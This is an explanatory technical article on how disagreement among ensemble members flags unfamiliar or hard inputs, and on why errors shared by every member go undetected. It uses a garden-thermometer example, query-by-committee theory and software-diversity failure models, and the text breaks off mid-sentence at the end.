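# Ensemble disagreement as a warning of unfamiliar inputs, and the errors it misses when members share biases

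## What ensemble disagreement is and what it is used for

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of models, called members, trained for the same task. Ensemble disagreement is any measure of how far the members' predictions differ on one input, such as the spread of five temperature estimates or the share of image classifiers that vote against the majority. Engineers use it as a warning that an input may be unlike the training data. A single model returns an answer even for such an input, and it can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. Models trained separately often give different answers to unfamiliar inputs, so a wide spread is a reason to distrust the prediction. The method fails when every member makes the same mistake, because their predictions then agree.

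### Fitting a model, and what the seed changes

These models learn from labelled examples, each of which pairs an input with a label meant to be the correct answer. Training treats every label as correct, even when it is wrong.

Take a thermometer in a garden. Somebody reads it once an hour from eight in the morning to six in the evening and wants a rule that gives the temperature at any time of day. The time is the input, the reading is the label, and the eleven pairs are the training data. The model is a flexible curve whose shape depends on a number of adjustable quantities, its weights. Training begins with some initial curve, measures how far the curve misses the readings, shifts the weights a little so that it misses by less, and repeats. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a standard introduction to the subject, write the quantity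 that training tries to make small as an average over the N examples:

$$R_{emp}(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(h(x_i), y_i)$$

Here h is the rule (the curve), x_i is an input, y_i is its label, and ℓ is the loss, a penalty that grows with the gap between prediction and label. If the penalty is the square of the gap and the curve passes through 18 degrees where the reading was 20, the penalty for that reading is 4.

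The user wants a low average loss over all the inputs the model will ever be given. Training has no access to those inputs, so it minimizes the average loss over the training examples instead. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that the rule with the lowest loss on the examples will normally differ from the rule that would do best overall. The difference can be large with a flexible curve, because many differently shaped curves pass close to all eleven readings and training returns only one of them. The set of all rules of a given kind that fit the training data is called the version space.

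Which curve the program returns depends partly on chance. The starting weights are random, and the program usually goes through the examples in a random order. Both come from a random-number generator, and the seed is the number that starts it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) treats the seed as one more input to an otherwise deterministic procedure. The same data give the same curve unless the seed changes.

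The simplest way to build an ensemble is to run the same training program on the same data several times, changing only the seed. When the members are neural networks, the result is usually called a deep ensemble. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes it as models that share one architecture (the internal layout of the network) and start from different random points. Builders can also give the members different data or different architectures. Whichever method they use, five members need five training runs, and then five predictions for each input.

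### Five curves and one thermometer

Suppose we train five flexible curves on the eleven readings, each from a different random seed. At half past eleven in the morning, all five give a temperature within 0.3 degrees of 20, because the readings at eleven and noon leave them little room to differ. Midnight is six hours after the last reading, so no nearby reading constrains the curves. One levels off, another continues the evening's fall, and a third turns upwards. Their values for midnight might be 14, 9, 17, 11 and 4 degrees. This range of 13 degrees is a reason not to plan around the average.

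The spread at midnight is a side effect of training several flexible models on data that stop at six o'clock. Nobody programmed the curves to recognise midnight as unfamiliar. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues, 2026), which compares uncertainty methods for engineering simulations, stresses that ensemble disagreement involves no explicit comparison between a new input and the training inputs. It works only if the members happen to respond differently where data are missing. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) accordingly calls it an indirect signal of how well the training data cover a situation.

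Suppose the thermometer reads two degrees high. Every label is then two degrees too high, and all five curves follow the labels. At half past eleven they still give about 20 degrees, within 0.3 degrees of one another, while the air in the garden is at 18. This is a shared error, meaning that several members give the same wrong answer to the same input. Adding more curves would not expose it, because each would learn from the same faulty readings. The agreement shows that the readings leave the curves little room to differ, but it is no evidence of whether the readings are right.

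Ensemble members can also share an error when the labels are correct. If a cloud covers the sun from 11:10 to 11:50, the air cools and warms again between two readings, and five smooth curves fitted to the readings will all miss the dip even if the thermometer is perfect.

### Three reasons to doubt a prediction

The garden example includes all three of the conditions that most often make a prediction doubtful. Midnight is an unfamiliar input, one unlike those in the training data. The technical term is out-of-distribution, and *probly* (2026), which describes software for handling uncertainty, calls such an input "the prototypical case of ignorance".

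A hard input is one of a familiar kind on which trained models often err. An example is the quarter of an hour in which the sun clears a neighbour's roof and the temperature rises steeply. There are readings from before and after it, and the temperature at each minute has a definite typical value, but a smooth curve fitted to hourly readings rises too gradually.

Data are noisy when the outcome varies while the input stays the same. If the temperature on a gusty afternoon swings by a degree from one minute to the next, even a person who knew exactly how temperature depends on the time of day could not predict the next reading to better than about a degree. In classification, where the answer is one of a fixed list of categories, the equivalent is an input that falls where two categories overlap. *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity* (2022) uses "truly ambiguous" only for such inputs,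 not for inputs that are mislabeled.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A few readings taken at night would fix the problem at midnight, and readings every five minutes would fix the one at the roofline, but no number of extra readings will make the gusts predictable from the clock. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (2024), a philosophical study of systems that may decline to answer, notes that an outlier can be detected from the training inputs alone, whereas identifying an ambiguous input also requires the labels, because the ambiguity lies in which answers go with which inputs. Ensemble members learn from inputs and labels together, so their predictions can scatter for any of these reasons, and a user who sees only the spread cannot tell which one caused it.

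When members output probabilities, the doubt within each member can be partly separated from the disagreement between members. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares two groups of doctors. In the first, every doctor says they are too unsure to make a diagnosis, and in the second, each doctor is sure but their diagnoses contradict one another. The average prediction can be the same even split between the possible illnesses in both groups, but a patient should react differently to them. *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons* (Bernardino and Aparicio, 2026) measures doubt by entropy, which is zero for a certain prediction and largest for an even split. The entropy of the averaged prediction is exactly the average entropy of the members' own predictions plus the disagreement between members. In the doctors example, the first group's entropy comes entirely from each doctor's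 own doubt, and the second group's comes entirely from disagreement.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

A related distinction is between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome and remains even when the rule is known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which rule is right, and suitable evidence could remove it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin toss with the meaning of the Swahili word "kichwa". A person who knows no Swahili may give even odds that the word means head or tail, just as they would for the coin. Their uncertainty about the word is epistemic because they can look it up, while their uncertainty about the toss is aleatoric. By these definitions, the gusts are aleatoric, while midnight and the roofline are mostly epistemic.

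The word "suitable" matters. Many papers define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, but Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that this is too simple. His counterexample has two kinds of input. All the training examples are of kind 0, and their labels are fair coin flips. Kind-1 inputs all share one hidden label, either 0 or 1, which is unrelated to the flips. A model's uncertainty about that label is epistemic by any reasonable standard, since someone who knew the hidden value would have none. Yet no amount of kind-0 data would reduce it, while a single kind-1 example would remove it.

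The faulty thermometer fits this description. One reading from an accurate instrument beside it would reveal the two-degree error, which ten thousand more readings from the faulty one would not reduce. So the error belongs to epistemic uncertainty, but the spread of the five curves does not reflect it. Practitioners routinely report ensemble disagreement as though it measured epistemic uncertainty, but it can reflect only the part that leaves separately trained models free to differ.

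Researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" loosely enough to hide the gap. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* finds that they attach several distinct mathematical quantities to each word. The review chapter *Machine Learning* (2025), which contrasts the habits of physicists and machine-learning researchers, notes that machine-learning researchers usually use "epistemic uncertainty" to mean the uncertainty in a model's parameters after training. That definition includes uncertainty about the shape of the curve at midnight but excludes uncertainty about the thermometer. The wider sense is the useful one for a person who has to rely on a prediction, since a wrong temperature does the same harm whatever caused it.

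### Uses

Ensemble disagreement can be measured without knowing the correct answer for an input, so people use it when correct answers are expensive to obtain or arrive too late.

One use of ensemble disagreement is choosing which examples to label. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (Chepkasov, Shapeev and Kvashnin, 2026) describes ensembles of typically three to eight models that predict the energies of groups of atoms and the forces on those atoms. Researchers use the models' disagreement to choose which arrangements of atoms to label with computationally demanding quantum-mechanical calculations.

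Disagreement is also used to decide when to pass a case to a human. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) run five models alongside a commercial detector of bleeding in the brain. They advise the radiologist to read the scan in the conventional way and give the detector's answer less weight when too few of the five models agree with it.

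In robotics, disagreement can stop a robot before it acts on a prediction that has no basis in its training. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) use an ensemble to predict the consequences of each movement. They treat a movement as a hazard if the predictions diverge beyond a set threshold, and replace the planned action with a fallback that avoids such hazards.

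The newest of these uses is checking one language model with another. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, pass the first model's answer through a second model and measure how improbable its words are under the second model. A high value marks a likely error. The pair is an ensemble only in a loose sense, since the models may differ in size and maker and only one of them writes an answer, but the method still treats disagreement as a warning.

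A missed warning does more harm in some of these settings than in others. If the ensemble overlooks an arrangement of atoms when choosing examples for labelling, the training set is less efficient, but a later round may still select that arrangement. A radiologist who relaxes because five models agree with the detector may miss a bleed. The same ensemble could therefore be good enough for choosing training examples in a laboratory but unsafe for checking scans in a clinic.

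Tangsali and colleagues warn that an unfamiliar input need not produce high uncertainty and that a familiar one may still produce a large error, so in any setting a user has to check both whether disagreement rises on unfamiliar inputs and how often the members are wrong together when they agree. If the five curves had all been of a type that levels off after the last reading, they would have agreed at midnight too, and the user would have had no warning that the input was unfamiliar. A user can check for this problem by giving the ensemble inputs known to be unfamiliar and measuring the spread. The spread can't show how often the members are wrong together, so checking that takes evidence from outside the ensemble, such as known correct answers or a second thermometer. A good result on one check doesn't guarantee a good result on the other, since the five curves could spread apart at midnight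 and still be two degrees wrong at noon.

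## Why members agree on familiar inputs and diverge on unfamiliar ones

The five garden curves agree at half past eleven and diverge at midnight. Two lines of theory explain why, precisely enough to support calculations. The first treats the members as random draws from the version space, the set of rules that fit the training data, and is clearest on hard inputs. The second follows the weights through training and explains why the members diverge on unfamiliar inputs. Both rest on assumptions that can fail without changing the spread of the members' predictions.

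### Members drawn from the version space

In *Query by Committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) proposed using disagreement between models to choose which examples to label. They train a committee of models on the same labelled examples, drawing each member at random from the models that fit all of those examples. Then they find an input that splits the committee evenly between two classes, ask for its correct label, add it to the training data and train again.

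Every member fits the examples seen so far, so each is drawn from the version space, the set of rules that fit those examples. If the examples settle the answer for a new input, all the rules in the version space give that answer and the members must agree. On inputs where the rules differ, randomly drawn members will sometimes differ too. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) defines the disagreement region as the set of inputs on which at least two rules in the version space differ.

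The high-low game is the simplest illustration. Somebody picks a secret threshold between 0 and 1. Numbers below the threshold are labelled 0, and numbers at or above it are labelled 1. *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* (Freund, Seung and colleagues, 1997) analyses the game with all thresholds equally likely at the start. Suppose the learner knows that 0.4 is labelled 0 and 0.6 is labelled 1. The threshold must then lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and each ensemble member is a threshold picked at random from that interval.

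All members give 0 at 0.2. At 0.45 a member gives 1 only if its threshold lies between 0.4 and 0.45, which is a quarter of the interval. Write F for the share of the version space that gives 1. Two members disagree if one comes from that share and the other from the rest, and this can happen in either order, so

$$P(\text{two members disagree}) = 2F(1-F)$$

At 0.45 this is 2 × 0.25 × 0.75, or 37.5%. At 0.5 it reaches its maximum of 50%.

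| Input | Share of rules giving 1 | Chance that two members disagree | Average information from the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 0 bits |
| 0.45 | 25% | 37.5% | 0.81 bits |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 1 bit |
| 0.95 | 100% | 0% | 0 bits |

The formula also gives the chance that a member is wrong, provided the true threshold is a random draw from the interval. The true threshold and a member's threshold are then two independent draws, just as two members' thresholds are, so a member errs at 0.45 with probability 37.5%. For inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average disagreement rate and the average error rate are both a third of the interval's length, here about 6.7%. Freund and colleagues use this equality to decide when to stop, because the error is probably small after a long run of inputs without a disagreement. The equality is the best reason to treat agreement as a sign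 of accuracy, but it requires the true threshold to have the same distribution as the members' thresholds.

An input can lie in the disagreement region even though nearly all the rules agree on it. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* describes a worst case in which the region covers every input. This would happen with the true rule and 100 others, each wrong on a different hundredth of the inputs. Exactly one rule would be wrong on any given input, so two rules picked at random would disagree on it only about 2% of the time, and a random ensemble of five would include the wrong rule about 5% of the time. A small ensemble can therefore be unanimous on an input even when the data don't determine the answer.

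### Why disputed inputs are worth labelling

The information gained from a label, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which it shrinks the version space. At 0.5 either label halves the interval, gaining one bit. At 0.2 the label is already known, so the gain is zero. At 0.45 the label 1 would cut the interval to a quarter, gaining two bits, but it comes up only a quarter of the time. The label 0 leaves three quarters of the interval and gains about 0.4 bits, so the average gain at 0.45 is 0.81 bits.

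If the threshold is known to lie between 0.4 and 0.6, four out of five random inputs fall outside that interval, and labeling them gives no information. This fraction grows as the interval shrinks. After n random examples the interval is on average 2/(n+2) long, so the average error is 2/(3(n+2)). A learner who always asks about the midpoint halves the interval each time, so the error after n questions is 1/(3 × 2ⁿ). Ten such questions reduce the error to about 0.03%, which would take more than 2,000 random examples.

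A committee of two cannot find the midpoint exactly. It screens random inputs one at a time and selects for labelling only those on which its members disagree. The error still falls exponentially, but more slowly. Seung and colleagues calculated the same contrast for perceptrons, classifiers that decide by which side of a flat boundary an input falls on, and Freund and colleagues later proved the exponential rate for perceptrons under nearly uniform conditions. In the perceptron simulations, a committee of two did hardly better than random examples until more labels had accumulated. Disagreements also become rarer as the error falls, so the committee has to screen more unlabelled inputs to find each one. At an error of 0.03%, it would screen about 3,000 inputs for each one it selected.

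Information gain alone can be a poor guide to which label to request. Freund and colleagues consider two high-low games played side by side, where each input belongs to one game. A learner that only queries the midpoint of the first game gains a full bit each time but never learns the second threshold, so its error stays above a fixed level. A committee that receives inputs from both games keeps disagreeing about the second, so it keeps requesting labels there. Choosing queries by disagreement on inputs as they naturally arrive takes into account how often each kind occurs.

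These proofs assume labels without noise. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) extends the theory to noisy labels. With noise, a single example can't rule out a threshold, so the learner has to compare error rates. Two rules in the version space can differ only inside the disagreement region, so sampling labels only there can magnify the difference between their error rates. The factor is one divided by the region's share of all inputs. If the region covers a fifth of the inputs, the factor is five, which makes it much easier to tell which rule is worse.

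### Hard inputs near a boundary

The input 0.5 is familiar, since it lies between two training inputs and is only 0.1 from each. The members disagree on it because it is close to the boundary between the classes, and the data do not determine exactly where that boundary is. They all agree on 0.01, which is far from both training inputs. In the high-low game, disagreement therefore marks hard inputs, regardless of their distance from the data.

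The same happens in any classifier that compares a score with a cutoff. Suppose five members give the scores −0.2, −0.1, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, and a score above zero means "cat". Three members vote for "cat" and two against. Adding 3 to every score makes the vote unanimous but leaves the scores exactly as far apart. Small differences between members change votes only near the cutoff. Counting votes will therefore give many warnings on hard inputs of a familiar kind, even when the scores are no more spread out than on easy inputs.

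To explain the scatter at midnight in the garden, we need rules more flexible than thresholds, with more freedom than the training examples can constrain.

### Weights that training does not move

The garden curve can be built from 24 bumps, one centred on each hour and narrow enough to reach zero by the neighbouring hours. A weight sets the height of each bump, and the predicted temperature is the sum of the bumps. The eleven readings from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. determine eleven of the weights. The other thirteen don't affect the predictions at those hours, so training leaves them at the starting values set by the random seed. Each member's prediction for midnight is therefore its starting weight for the midnight bump, and the spread of the members' predictions is the spread of those starting weights.

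This model is linear: the prediction is a weighted sum, even though the curve itself is not straight. In general, let an input x be a list of d numbers (here the heights of the 24 unweighted bumps at a given time) and let w be the list of weights. The prediction x·w multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose there are fewer training examples than weights, and that some choice of weights fits all of them exactly. Training lowers half the sum of the squared errors by moving the weights a little at a time against its gradient, the direction of steepest increase:

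$$\nabla L(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i \cdot w - y_i)\, x_i$$

The gradient is a sum of multiples of the training inputs, so every step moves the weights along those inputs. Any part of the starting weights w₀ that is perpendicular to all the training inputs never changes. Write P_N for the operation that keeps this perpendicular part of a list and discards the rest. At the end of training

$$w_{\text{final}} = w_{\text{fit}} + P_N w_0$$

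where w_fit depends only on the data and is the same for every seed. Members can therefore differ at x only through the product of x with P_N w₀, which equals the product of P_N x with w₀. If the program draws each starting weight independently with mean 0 and variance α², the variance of such a weighted sum is α² times the sum of the squared coefficients:

$$\text{Var}[f(x)] = \alpha^2 \lVert P_N x \rVert^2$$

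The double bars denote the length of a vector. In words, the spread at an input depends on how much of that input points in directions that no training input covers.

In a small example, each member is a linear model with two weights, trained on a single input, (1,0), with the label 2. Training changes only the first weight, which ends at 2. A member that starts at (0.5, −1.2) finishes at (2, −1.2), and one that starts at (−0.3, 0.8) finishes at (2, 0.8). Both predict 2 at (1,0), where the variance is zero. At (0,1) they predict −1.2 and 0.8, and over many seeds the variance there is α². At (3,0), well outside the data, both predict 6 and the variance is again zero, because this input lies in the same direction as the training input and all members extend the same straight line to it. If the true relationship levels off after (1,0), all members make the same error at (3,0).

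### The size of the spread depends on a training setting

Young, who proves this formula, compares it with the uncertainty of someone who knows the distribution of the true weights. If those weights are random draws with mean 0 and variance τ², that person, after seeing the data, would assign the prediction at x a variance of τ²‖P_N x‖². The ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times that. The ensemble therefore understates the variance a hundredfold if α is a tenth of τ and overstates it ninefold if α is three times τ. The data cannot correct this mismatch, because α is a setting of the training program.

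Young checked the formula by training ensembles of 256 members, each with 60 weights, on 20 examples, varying the starting scale by a factor of roughly 300. The observed variance matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%, but it matched the true uncertainty only where α equaled τ.

The factor is the same for every input, so in this model a wrong scale doesn't change the ranking, and the inputs that members disagree on most are still the most uncertain. But a wrong scale makes a fixed alarm level unreliable, such as "distrust any prediction with a spread above two degrees". The ranking also depends on the assumption that the true weights are equally uncertain in every direction. If some weights are likely to be large and others are almost certainly near zero, equal starting variances will put the inputs in the wrong order.

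A linear ensemble can be trained to show the right amount of disagreement. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) proves that each member is an exact draw from the Bayesian posterior, the range of beliefs justified after seeing the data, under three conditions. The member's reference weights come from the same distribution as the true weights, training penalises the member for moving away from its reference weights, and its labels carry fresh random noise of the same size as the noise in the data. People who build ordinary deep ensembles don't deliberately meet any of these conditions, and they seldom know the distribution of the true weights.

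When all the members train on the same noisy labels, an ensemble can understate uncertainty, especially near the training data. *On Uncertainty Quantification for Near-Bayes Optimal Algorithms* (2024) found this in a small regression experiment that compared the exact posterior with an ensemble whose members differed only in their random starting functions. This is to be expected, since noisy labels leave some doubt about the true values even at the training inputs, and members that all learn from the same labels do not reproduce that doubt.

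### The extension to neural networks

The derivation assumes that the output is a weighted sum of the weights, which is not true of a neural network, but it holds approximately for very wide networks, which have many units in each layer. When thousands of weights contribute to the output, each needs to change only slightly to fit the data, and the output changes almost in proportion to these small changes. The network then behaves like a linear model in which x is replaced by a list of sensitivities, one for each weight, recording how much the output at x changes when that weight changes.

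Multiplying the sensitivities at two inputs pairwise and adding up the products gives the neural tangent kernel, Θ. It measures how far a training step on one input shifts the prediction at the other. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, start from the known solution for an infinitely wide network trained on squared error:

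$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,(Y - f_0(X))$$

Here f₀ is the random function that the untrained network computes, X stands for the training inputs and Y for their labels. Training corrects f₀ by the amount it misses at each training input, and the kernel carries the corrections over to other inputs. With a single training input x₁, the fraction of the correction that reaches x is q = Θ(x,x₁)/Θ(x₁,x₁), and the variance across seeds is

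$$\text{Var}[f_\infty(x)] = \text{Var}[f_0(x) - q\,f_0(x_1)]$$

At the training input, q is 1, so the two terms cancel and all members agree. At an input whose kernel value with x₁ is zero, training leaves each member at its random starting value. The linear example is a special case in which the fraction q equals a at an input (a,b), and the variance is α²b², as before.

The labels do not appear in this variance, so replacing them all with arbitrary numbers would not change the spread. Random network distillation also needs no labels from the task. It trains one network to copy the outputs of another whose random weights never change, and uses the copying error at a new input as a sign of novelty. Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* that in the limit of infinite width, the square of this error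 has the same distribution as the variance of an ensemble, apart from a factor of two. In that limit, the ensemble's spread measures only how well the training inputs cover the new one. Zanger and colleagues add that the distribution of trained networks is not, as it stands, a Bayesian posterior.

Real networks have finite width, which adds a second source of variation. The seed changes the kernel as well as the starting function, so members also differ in how they carry corrections from one input to another. This part of the spread does depend on the labels. Kobayashi and colleagues separated the two sources in a toy problem with inputs on a plane, using 300 networks with 512 hidden units each. The variance from the starting functions varied with distance to the training points, while the variance from the kernels varied with the angle. The kernel's contribution shrinks in inverse proportion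 to width but remained noticeable in fairly wide networks. Removing either source also changed how ordinarily trained networks responded to unfamiliar images, and the better choice depended on the images.

For classifiers, the linear approximation holds only under further conditions. Their usual loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the score of the correct class grows, so training that fits every example perfectly pushes the scores towards infinity. The weights then move too far for the approximation to hold. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* that it still holds in wide networks if training penalises movement away from the starting weights, or if the labels are softened so that every class has some positive probability. When they trained a network to tell odd from even handwritten digits, its kernel diverged under ordinary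 training but stayed almost constant under a small penalty.

The kernel account therefore does not strictly cover a deep ensemble of classifiers trained in the usual way. Where it does apply, Plenk and colleagues find a shortfall like the one in the regression experiment. Even when the starting scale is matched to the Bayesian model, their approximation to the ensemble's variance is never larger than the corresponding Bayesian approximation.

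### Three premises

A user who treats agreement as a sign that an answer is right has to assume three things about the task and the members, and neither derivation proves them.

The members must be able to represent the true rule, or they may all agree on a wrong answer. In the high-low game, with the threshold between 0.4 and 0.6, every member labels 0.95 as 1. But the two known examples fit a single threshold no better than they fit a rule in which the correct label switches back to 0 above 0.9. If that second rule is the true one, every member is wrong at 0.95, because none can represent the switch back.

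Query by committee would never discover the mistake, because it requests labels only for inputs on which members differ, and those all lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Each label narrows the interval and lowers the disagreement rate towards zero, while the members stay wrong on the top tenth of the inputs. Labelling ten random inputs would give a 65% chance of including one above 0.9. No threshold could fit both a label of 0 there and the label of 1 at 0.6, so the conflict would show that the assumption had failed. It is therefore worth labelling some inputs on which all members agree, even though the theory of information gain assigns them no value.

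The members also have to sample the possible rules widely. Freund and colleagues' guarantee still holds if the guess about which rules are likely is wrong, provided it does not underrate any group of rules by more than some fixed factor λ. The number of unlabelled inputs to screen then grows by about λ². If training never produces a certain kind of rule, no finite λ is large enough and the guarantee no longer holds. Random seeds do not ensure wide sampling. Osband and colleagues give the example of a learner that has only received rewards of zero. Members trained on different resamplings of that experience may all predict zero everywhere, including in situations none of them has encountered. Young proves that consistent training can even reduce the spread among members to zero while the uncertainty remains.

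The sampling can be very narrow in graph neural networks, which process data made of linked nodes, such as molecules or road maps. Each layer combines the values at a node with those at its neighbours. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) trained ensembles of five on eight datasets and found that separately seeded members converged to very similar predictions. On a road network, where the task was to fill in missing traffic speeds, the ensemble's estimated total uncertainty was low everywhere and sometimes rose at nodes that had training data. A Gaussian process, a statistical model with an explicit assumption about how smoothly speeds vary, gave uncertainty that increased away from the data. Vieira and colleagues link the members' similarity to the repeated averaging over neighbours, which smooths away differences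 between members. Their result is a strong reason not to assume that a method that works on photographs will work on other data.

Finally, disagreement can signal that a case is new only if what is new about it appears in the input. The garden curves take only the time of day as input. If somebody fits them to readings from July and uses them in January, all five still give about 20 degrees at half past eleven, because the input is the same as it was in July. Including the date would let the curves differ in January, as long as the July readings left the weights attached to the date free to vary from seed to seed.

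## Why an error made by every member produces no disagreement

The July curves would all be wrong in January without disagreeing. How much error can go undetected when members agree depends on how likely a newly trained member is to get each input wrong.

### The failure probability of an input

The idea comes from research on software for tasks such as flight control. Engineers hoped to make such programs more reliable by having separate teams each write a version and taking a vote among the outputs. Hardware designers usually assumed that components fail independently, an assumption that could easily be carried over to programs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out what that assumption requires. They considered everyone who might write a program to a given specification and defined θ(x) as the proportion whose program would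 give a wrong output on input x.

With machine-learning models, the training procedure replaces the population of programmers, and running it with a new seed is like picking another programmer at random. The failure probability θ(x) is then the chance that a trained model errs on x. Estimating it takes many training runs and the correct label for x. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same image classifier 60,000 times on small photographs in ten categories, changing only the seed. Of these runs, 36.2% classified one test photograph correctly and 60.7% classified another correctly, so θ is about 0.64 for the first and 0.39 for the second.

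The networks were almost equally good. Jordan estimates that their accuracy on new photographs of the same kind varied between runs with a standard deviation of only 0.033 percentage points. The variation in θ therefore comes almost entirely from differences between photographs, rather than from some seeds producing better networks.

Take a task with two possible answers and two members trained from unrelated seeds. On a given input each member errs with probability θ, whatever the other one does, so both are wrong with probability θ². They disagree when exactly one of them errs, which can happen in two ways:

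$$P(\text{disagree on } x) = 2\theta(x)\,(1-\theta(x))$$

| θ | Two members disagree | Both are wrong | Five members all agree | All five are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 18% | 1% | 59% | 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 6% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 18% | 81% | 59% | 59% |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Disagreement is zero at both ends of the table, where the members are all right or all wrong. It is also the same at 0.1 and 0.9, so an input that nine members in ten get wrong produces as much disagreement as one that nine in ten get right. This symmetry follows from the high-low game's formula, 2F(1−F), where F is the share of rules that answer 1. In a two-answer task, θ equals either F or 1−F, depending on the label, and the formula has the same value for both. Disagreement can therefore be measured without the label, but it can't show which side is correct, even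 in a larger ensemble that measures the split more precisely.

Real data contain inputs with θ close to 1. Faghih, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Architectures, One Error*, trained ten kinds of classifier, with five seeds each, to identify the land cover in each pixel of an image of farmland. All ten misclassified the same 1,156 of the 39,191 test pixels, about 3%, on every seed. On a single seed, 83% of the wrong predictions for the pixels that all ten missed mistook one particular class for another. A group of inputs on which nearly all members make the same error is a blind spot. Comparing the ten classifiers gives no warning when they all choose the same wrong class.

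### Joint errors over all inputs

The joint error rate is the share of inputs on which two members are both wrong. On one input this happens with probability θ², so over all inputs the rate is the average of θ². The variance of θ is by definition the average of θ² minus the square of the average θ. Writing E for an average over inputs and rearranging gives

$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

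The first term on the right is the rate that independent errors would produce, and the variance is the excess over it. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate the excess with two coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails together 26% of the time, compared with 25% if they were independent. The excess arises because the coins share the condition, just as two members share the input, even though neither coin influences the other.

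When one member fails on an unknown input, that is evidence that θ, the probability that a member fails on a given input, is high there, so the second member is more likely to fail too. Errors are independent over all inputs only if θ is the same for every input, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. They add that rare errors are not necessarily independent, because θ can be low on average and still vary a great deal.

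Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give an example with five inputs. One input makes up 99% of use and never causes a failure. On each of the other four, a randomly chosen program fails with a probability θ between 0.1 and 0.7. Overall, such a program fails 0.58% of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together about 0.0034% of the time. In the example, they do so 0.37% of the time (the average of θ²), roughly 110 times as often. When one program fails, the second also fails 64% of the time.

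Experiments support the direction of this result. In a study by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, separately written programs failed together more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) found 429 coincident failures among 48 AI-written programs, compared with about 115 expected under independence.

Three ensembles with the same average error show what the variance does to a warning:

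| Where members err | Average error | Disagreement | Joint error | Errors of one member that a second would expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.05 on every input | 5% | 9.5% | 0.25% | 95% |
| θ = 0.5 on a tenth of inputs, 0 elsewhere | 5% | 5% | 2.5% | 50% |
| θ = 1 on a twentieth of inputs, 0 elsewhere | 5% | 0% | 5% | 0% |

An accuracy test on single members would give the same result for all three. In the first ensemble, somebody who checks every input on which two members differ will catch nearly all of either member's errors. In the third, that person will never have anything to check. Averaging 2θ(1−θ) over the inputs gives the general relation for two-answer tasks:

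$$\text{disagreement} = 2\,(\text{average error} - \text{joint error})$$

At a fixed average error, each additional percentage point of joint error lowers disagreement by two points. A low disagreement rate can therefore mean that the members seldom err or that they err together, and labels are needed to tell which.

Adding members makes a majority vote more reliable on inputs where θ, the probability that a member errs, is below one half, and less reliable where it is above. At θ = 0.6, a single member errs 60% of the time, a majority of three errs 65% of the time and a majority of five 68%, and the error rate approaches 100% as more members are added. Even when θ never exceeds one half, voting reduces errors less than it would if members erred independently, because they tend to find the same inputs difficult. Eckhardt and Lee had no measurements of θ, so they assumed a distribution in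 which it never exceeds 0.1 and a single program fails twice in 10,000 uses on average. Under that assumption, they needed seventeen programs to bring the failure probability below one in a billion, while the formula for independent failures gives five.

Kim, Theisen and colleagues (2024), in *How many classifiers do we need?*, measured how θ, which they call the point-wise error rate, is distributed for neural networks. A general inequality guarantees only that the share of inputs with θ above one half is at most four times the joint error rate. Among networks that fit their training data perfectly, the ratio of that share to the joint error rate was below 4/3 in every case but one, and they conjecture that this holds generally. If it does, a joint error rate of 3% between pairs means that the majority of a very large ensemble errs on no more than about 4% of inputs. This limits how common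 blind spots can be but does not help locate them.

All these formulas are averages over everything the procedure could have produced. A particular pair of members can do better or worse than average, and Eckhardt and Lee note that two programs may happen to fail on entirely separate inputs. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that the averages can guide design decisions, but that any system actually built must be measured itself.

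Members can also come from two different procedures, A and B, each with its own failure probabilities. The joint error rate then becomes

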